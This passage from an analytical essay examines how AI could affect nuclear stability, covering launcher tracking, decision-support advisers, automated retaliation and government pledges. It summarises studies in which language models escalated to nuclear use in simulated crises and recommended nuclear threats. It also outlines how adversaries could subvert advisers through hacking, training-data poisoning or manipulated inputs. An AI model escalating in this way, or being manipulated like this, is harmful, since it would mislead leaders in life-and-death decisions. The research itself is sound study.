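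Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on the same 2022 panel as Allison, explains such behaviour. She found that quantum sensors were unlikely to greatly improve the search for submarines, but that armed forces would probably invest in them anyway because military planners consider failing to prepare worse than overreacting. The same incentive applies to AI. All of this is evidence that belief in an unproven technology can cause an arms race. It is much weaker evidence that such belief could cause a first strike, since no state has launched one in response to missile defence.

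### The dangerous early period

Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking launchers. Users don't yet know the system's weaknesses, and rivals don't know what it can do. Geist and Lohn expect the risk to fall as the system improves and people learn its limits, especially if this happens in peacetime. They think AI could eventually make fewer errors than the people it replaces.

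*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) divides this process into three stages. At first people overrate the technology and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that were already mature. Finally, experience brings people's expectations into line with the technology's performance.

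Horowitz agrees with Geist and Lohn that the early stage is the most dangerous, but he sees another risk later, when a commander who distrusts a good warning system may miss its evidence that an alarm is false. He concedes that a little distrust can help guard against automation bias. The model of hype followed by disappointment is only a sketch, and he notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never followed it.

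People learn to judge a technology by using it, but nobody can practise a disarming strike on a real enemy, so the owner of a tracking system might remain overconfident in it for decades. Even if the owner's experts came to understand the system's limits, they would probably keep them secret, and the rival could go on fearing a capability that its owner no longer trusted. Frequent upgrades would make the system even harder to judge, since each new version might have undiscovered weaknesses.

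Horowitz's hypothesis is easier to test. He proposes that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. He contrasts American officials, who kept a crew aboard the B-21 bomber partly because of its nuclear role, with Russians who have shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines. He expects automation to tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

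However, the Russian example is inconclusive. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest partly to its weak conventional forces, which is different from doubting its second strike. He also argues that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers. That explanation fits Russia and North Korea equally well. A better test would be a democracy that doubts its second strike, or an autocracy that is confident in its own.

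Horowitz objects that many pessimists expect states to act against their own interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to give an unreliable algorithm power over nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against scenarios in which machines launch missiles, but much weaker against the argument that states may act on what they believe AI can do. A state that builds more missiles or adopts launch under attack because it fears a rival's tracking system is pursuing its interests as it sees them. Horowitz admits that the evidence is too thin for "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

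### When better intelligence would reassure

Geist and Lohn also describe how AI might make rivals feel safer. If intelligence services could reliably detect preparations for an attack, governments would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. America's allies would also need less reassurance. Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 per cent. If better intelligence calmed its allies, the United States could reduce its arsenal, which would reassure Russia and China.

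AI could lower the risk of war only if all sides had equally good intelligence, benign intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems. Geist and Lohn warn that a state with worse intelligence than its rival would probably feel unacceptably vulnerable, and that an aggressor that believed it could predict its rival's reactions might take more risks.

Equal access to intelligence may not be enough to reassure rivals, though. If two states could each see exactly where the other's launchers were, both would be exposed to a first strike and have more reason to fear each other. Intelligence reassures when it shows that a rival is not preparing to attack, or how many weapons it has, without showing where they all are. Sensors good enough to provide that reassurance may well be able to locate the weapons too, and Geist and Lohn don't explain how states would prevent this.

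Their conditions look harder to meet now than in 2018. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to extending it included Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up. Schwartz and Horowitz project that China will go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. The United States is expanding its missile defences through its Golden Dome programme, and France plans to enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

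Having three large nuclear powers also makes it harder to agree on how many weapons are enough. Suppose the United States wanted as many weapons as Russia and China combined, while each of them wanted as many as the United States. No number above zero would satisfy all three. If the United States had 1,000, Russia and China would need 1,000 each, and the United States would then want 2,000.

Tracking creates a similar problem. The United States wants to find North Korea's launchers, and Allison points out that a technology able to track Chinese launchers would almost certainly track North Korean ones too. Beijing worries about the reverse, that a system meant for North Korean launchers could also track Chinese ones, and it would have to trust American assurances about the system's purpose.

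## Would AI advice make leaders more or less likely to use nuclear weapons?

Geist and Lohn examine two uses of AI in detail. One is finding a rival's launchers, and the other is a decision support system that advises leaders on whether to escalate in a crisis. They doubt that the United States will let AI control its launchers or command systems directly, but software can still influence human decisions, as computer simulations and data analysis already do.

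### Trust earned in wargames

Geist and Lohn thought AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human by 2040. When they wrote, DeepMind's AlphaGo had recently beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and the company was working on AI to play StarCraft, a computer game in which players build armies and manage supplies. Commanders who had seen AI win at wargames would probably value its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Relying on software every day for routes and schedules would add to that trust. Workshop participants disagreed about such systems, seemingly by age, which suggests that the leaders of 2040 will be more willing to rely on them.

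The technical part of this prediction is coming true sooner than expected. A DeepMind program reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, now play both sides of simulated nuclear crises.

It is less clear whether skill at such games deserves trust. Nobody has fought a nuclear exchange, so AI has no real examples to learn from. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have none either, and that simulations and exercises may partly fill the gap. But a nuclear wargame has no settled definition of winning, as Go does, so its designers have to choose one. A program that excels at the game has learned to win under the designers' assumptions about how leaders behave, which may be wrong.

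### Who gets fooled

In a nuclear crisis, the other side may want software that advises leaders to fail, whereas everyone involved in ordinary navigation or scheduling wants the software to work. The Subversionists at the workshops worried about such subversion, and Geist and Lohn describe three ways an adversary could attempt it. It could hack the system and alter the data going in or the advice coming out. It could corrupt the training data, for instance by planting false examples in public sources or by behaving for years in ways that set a false precedent. Or it could manipulate the inputs of a finished system. Researchers have made software misidentify images as whatever they chose by altering the images too slightly for people to notice. In a crisis, an adversary might do something similar with a particular sequence of troop movements and public statements.

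An attacker can manipulate an AI adviser's inputs without access to the system, so guarding the system closely is not enough. However, this seems harder to do in a crisis than with images. An attacker can test thousands of altered pictures on a similar program, but it could rehearse a false crisis only against its own guess at how the rival's adviser works.

The greater danger with an AI adviser is that its own users overrate it and follow bad advice, whereas the main danger with tracking systems is that an adversary overrates them. An adversary's beliefs still matter, because it may think it can fool the adviser. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that expects to escape retaliation because it is convinced the AI will classify a certain pattern of missile launches as harmless. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite wargames played by officers, officials and academics that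 offer some support for this concern. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. This would show that the hack encouraged them only if the rate was lower among groups without it.

Users can also make mistakes without an adversary's interference. VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, is probably the closest historical precedent for the adviser that Geist and Lohn describe. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

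### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and chose differently when the scenario changed.

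Payne (2026) ran a longer test in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time in response to nuclear threats and strikes.

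GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent move, but the game replaced it with all-out war, as it sometimes did to represent accidents.

The set-up explains some of this. Payne gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and in some scenarios he told players that their opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner. No people played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95 per cent.

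Escalating also helped models win. In games without a deadline, Claude regularly threatened all-out nuclear attack and won all six of its matches against other models, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four of its matches. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated and won six of eight. This makes Geist and Lohn's prediction about trust more worrying, because if armed forces choose an adviser for its record in wargames like these, they will choose one that escalates. The models would have ranked very differently in a game that counted any nuclear explosion as a defeat for both sides.

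Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used short multiple-choice questions instead. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

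The difference between under 2 per cent and 95 per cent arises partly because the first is a rate per question and the second is a rate per game. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The pressures that Payne built into his games probably account for much of the remaining difference.

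The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is harder to defend.

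A leader's staff could detect unstable advice by asking an AI model the same question several times, but this would not catch advice that is consistently bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Neither study shows what a president would do with such advice. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and those in the study by Jensen and colleagues only picked from a list. That study also had no human answers for comparison, so its models may be more or less cautious than the people they would advise.

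### Would leaders follow the advice?

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that the danger lies in the people who use today's AI, because it could amplify their blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* documents some of these blind spots, including psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. In its experiments, psychic numbing increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. An AI adviser that presents deaths as figures on a screen could plausibly make this numbing worse, although the experiments did not test AI.

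Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied trust in AI more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with help from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. A president who has used chatbots a little may therefore be more likely to trust AI advice too much than one who has never used them. But members of the public doing a simple task had much less reason to question the machine than a leader would have when deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

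*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers before Slovic and Lin's article, argues the opposite, that political leaders would neither hand over the decision nor blindly follow a machine's advice. The Cold War supports the first claim, since American and Soviet officials guarded their control over launch decisions. The second claim is weaker, because AI can affect a decision before the leader is involved. Staff may use it to summarise intelligence, estimate an enemy's intentions and draw up options. A president who rejects the AI's recommendation could still be choosing from options that AI helped to write.

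*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that decision support systems may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. The best test would be to have experienced officials handle the same crisis with and without an AI adviser.

### Better warnings and a shared adviser

AI might also prevent a mistaken launch. During the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the early warning system was wrong and did not pass its warning up the chain of command. If he had, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make such systems more reliable. States that rely on launch under attack would then face fewer false alarms. The systems would also miss fewer real attacks, which would make a surprise strike less attractive.

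AI that reduces false alarms lowers the risk only if it cuts them by a larger factor than it raises the share that officers believe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system gives one false alarm every ten years and officers would believe one in 20. They would then believe a false alarm about once every 200 years. If AI cut false alarms to one a century but officers came to believe 60 per cent of them, they would believe one about once every 167 years, so the more reliable system would be slightly more dangerous. Horowitz's life-cycle model suggests that trust is most likely to outgrow reliability early on, when people overrate a new technology.

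Geist and Lohn's most optimistic proposal is for a state to share its escalation adviser with its adversary. The adversary could then see which actions would provoke a response, and they think this might make miscalculation nearly impossible. But the adversary could also go just short of provoking a response, or study the system for ways to fool it. To address subversion, Geist and Lohn apply a principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An enemy might obtain the software anyway, so an adviser that doesn't meet this standard would be unsafe to use even in secret.

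Sharing the software would probably reveal less than hoped, because the advice would also depend on secret intelligence that neither side would want to share. The adversary could not be sure that it had the version in use, or that the leader would follow its advice. If the adviser is a language model that answers the same question differently on different runs, the adversary could use a copy to learn only which recommendations are likely.

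### Automated threats

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they considered a system that would go beyond giving advice and launch the surviving missiles automatically. Geist and Lohn report that the Soviets seem to have rejected it in favour of Perimetr, which left the launch decision to a person. Once switched on, Perimetr used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected an explosion, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If the link was down, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. Russian media say that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI.

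Geist and Lohn think automated retaliation is not a logical answer to problems such as crisis stability or compellence (forcing an adversary to do something it does not want to do). Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated retaliation might still help with coercion. They built on Schelling's idea about the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel shows that he cannot swerve. Similarly, a leader might make an irrational nuclear threat believable by leaving a computer to carry it out.

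In their three experiments, British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if it uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Respondents | Was the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? | Did people expect more accidents? |
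|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes: support for defying it was 9 points lower | No significant difference |

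The politicians became more willing to back down even though they didn't find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. In their later account, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest.

The experimenters also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would struggle to prove that it had switched on such a system, and might be bluffing. The results therefore suggest that automation could give a government making threats some extra leverage, which qualifies Geist and Lohn's claim about compellence. Their claim about crisis stability still looks right, because with an automatic launcher, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a war before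 anyone could question the alarm.

### What governments have promised

By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises differ in scope:

- The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.
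- Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- The American defence law for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

The Biden–Xi understanding is informal. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz called for a binding agreement among more nuclear powers to ban automated launch, with each country also writing the ban into its own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

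These promises deal most directly with machines that launch weapons by themselves, which Geist and Lohn already thought unlikely in the United States. AI Frontiers considers the Biden–Xi pledge easy to make because leaders didn't want to give up the decision. The pledge may still be useful, since the British experiments suggest that a government losing a war could be tempted to automate a threat.

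The promises offer less protection against bad advice. The 2022 statement covers human involvement in informing a decision as well as executing it, but that involvement helps little if people trust the machine too much. A more useful pledge might require leaders to hear an assessment prepared without AI, or require experts to test the AI adviser by trying to deceive it. Geist and Lohn want such tests, although they admit that testers cannot foresee every attack.

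None of the three statements restricts the use of AI to track a rival's launchers. A state could honor all three and still make its rival fear a first strike. The rival might respond by adopting a policy of launch under attack, which leaves a human in control but gives that person only minutes to decide.
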